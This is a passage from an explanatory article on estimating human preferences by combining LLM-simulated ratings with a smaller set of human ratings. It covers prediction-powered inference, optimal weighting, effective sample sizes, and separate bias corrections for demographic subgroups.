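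A rater's past judgments are closer to what a developer needs, and He and colleagues found that they carry some information specific to that rater. Using the rater's own examples instead of another rater's raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Accuracy levelled off after about four examples. Raters' spoken reasons helped most, but collecting them took about five times as long per item as automatically recording how raters used the interface.

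Even so, the simulations didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts each rater's own most frequent choice. They were also weakest where they would be most useful, which is when a rater disagreed with the majority. In those cases they gave the rater's answer 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. He et al. correctly point out that a prediction based on the majority would never be right in these cases, but that is a very weak baseline. The four models they used are several generations old.

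### Combining human and synthetic ratings

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge predicted a group's average opinion about as well as two people did, and averaging several such judges added little. A small human sample can help more, because it lets a developer measure the synthetic raters' bias and subtract it.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new assistant's answers to the old one's across 100,000 requests. A synthetic rater judges all of them and prefers the new assistant 62% of the time. People judge a random sample of 1,000 of these requests and prefer the new assistant 51% of the time. On the same 1,000, the synthetic rater prefers it 61% of the time, so it overestimates people's preference by about 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

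This method is called prediction-powered inference. Because the shared sample is random, the measured difference is right on average, however biased the synthetic rater is. But *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) warns that the correction can add noise when synthetic answers track human ones poorly. The remedy is to give the synthetic ratings a weight w:

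estimate = human average on the shared sample + w × (synthetic average on everything − synthetic average on the shared sample)

With w = 1, this is the calculation above. With w = 0, it ignores the synthetic ratings. If there are unlimited synthetic ratings, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (human rating − w × synthetic rating) divided by n, the number of human ratings. The best weight is c times the standard deviation of the human ratings divided by that of the synthetic ones, where c is the correlation between the two. The variance is then (1 − c²) times what it would be with human ratings alone, so

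effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − c²)

The table shows what 1,000 human ratings are worth, assuming that human and synthetic ratings vary equally:

| Correlation c | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,099 | 714 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 1,667 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 5,000 |

If synthetic ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with human ones, a million of them are worth about 100 human ratings, and giving them full weight is worse than discarding them. Synthetic ratings can replace a large share of human ones only if the two are closely correlated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which the synthetic ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ones, a correlation of about 0.84. By the same mathematics, a developer could then get about the precision of 200 human ratings by combining 65 human ratings with 2,000 synthetic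 ones, or 100 with 400.

Actual savings have been smaller. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (ICML 2025) reports that synthetic ratings reduced the number of human ratings needed to compare two models by up to 12.2%. Fine-tuning the judge for the task raised the maximum reduction to 24.8%. If synthetic ratings are unlimited, these savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5 between synthetic and human ratings.

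The correlation also has to hold across whatever the developer is averaging over. In the example, the developer averages over requests, so a synthetic rater can do well by recognising which requests the new assistant handles better. To estimate what share of the public prefers one particular answer, the developer averages over people, so the synthetic ratings must predict which people will prefer it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that a simulated user who gives the same answer for every participant provides no gain.

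Demographic personas are little better for this purpose. Raters' recorded characteristics explain only about 4% of the disagreement in the offensiveness data, so even if personas captured all of that 4%, 1,000 human ratings plus the personas would be only as informative as about 1,040 human ratings. Simulations based on interviews should do better, but the developer would also have to interview many people who don't supply ratings. That could be worthwhile only if the same interviews were used for many questions.

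The correction applies to an average and doesn't fix individual ratings. If a synthetic rater wrongly favours blunt answers in half of all pairs and wrongly favours gentle ones in the other half, the errors may cancel in the average, but a reward model trained on those ratings would still learn both mistakes. The method is therefore better suited to comparing assistants or measuring public opinion than to producing preference data.

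Developers can mix synthetic and human ratings for training, but with no similar guarantee that this will help. Xu and colleagues added ratings from personas to the data for a model that predicts how individual people rate texts. This reduced errors for offensiveness and conversation safety, but helped little for politeness and not at all for the quality of doctors' communication, where personal experience matters most. On the first two tasks, randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to represent both typical and dissenting views.

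### A separate correction for each group

A correction that is right for the public as a whole can be badly wrong for a minority. Suppose 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and both groups rate an assistant from 1 to 5. The synthetic ratings almost match A's but miss most of B's dissatisfaction.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.00 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
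| Synthetic average | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| After subtracting the overall difference (0.23) | 3.87 | 3.67 | 3.85 |

The overall figure is now correct, but the estimate for B is still more than a point too high, and the estimate for A is slightly worse than before. A developer who looked only at the corrected averages would conclude that the two groups were about equally satisfied. Subtracting each group's own difference (0.10 for A and 1.40 for B) corrects both estimates.

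Biases differ between groups in practice. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, for example, the woman's profile wrongly raised offensiveness ratings. Applying the same correction to every group would leave that error in place.

Correcting synthetic ratings separately for each group requires enough human ratings from every group. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, estimating a group's average to within 0.1 points takes about 384 ratings if all of them come from humans. Adding synthetic ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed to about 196 if the two correlate at 0.7, but only to about 350 if they correlate at 0.3. Ten groups would therefore need between 1,960 and 3,500 human ratings. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the public, so the developer has to recruit extra members of small groups and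 then weight each group by its real size.

The correlation can also differ between groups, and the savings will be smallest for the groups that models predict worst. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) therefore gives no universal threshold for how much human data is enough, and lists the subgroup as one of the factors that determine the amount.

The people who supply the ratings must also resemble the rest of their group. If older members drop out more often, the measured difference mostly reflects younger ones. Developers can give the remaining older members more weight and combine the weighted ratings with the synthetic ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the result is valid if either the weights or the model that predicts people's ratings is correct. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this approach to ratings from personas. In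 its test with PRISM, however, language models also played the human raters and were allowed to abstain to simulate dropout.

None of this works for groups the developer hasn't recorded. If group B consists of people with a particular religion and nobody asked about religion, the developer can calculate only the overall correction and can't tell from the average of 3.85 that anything is wrong.
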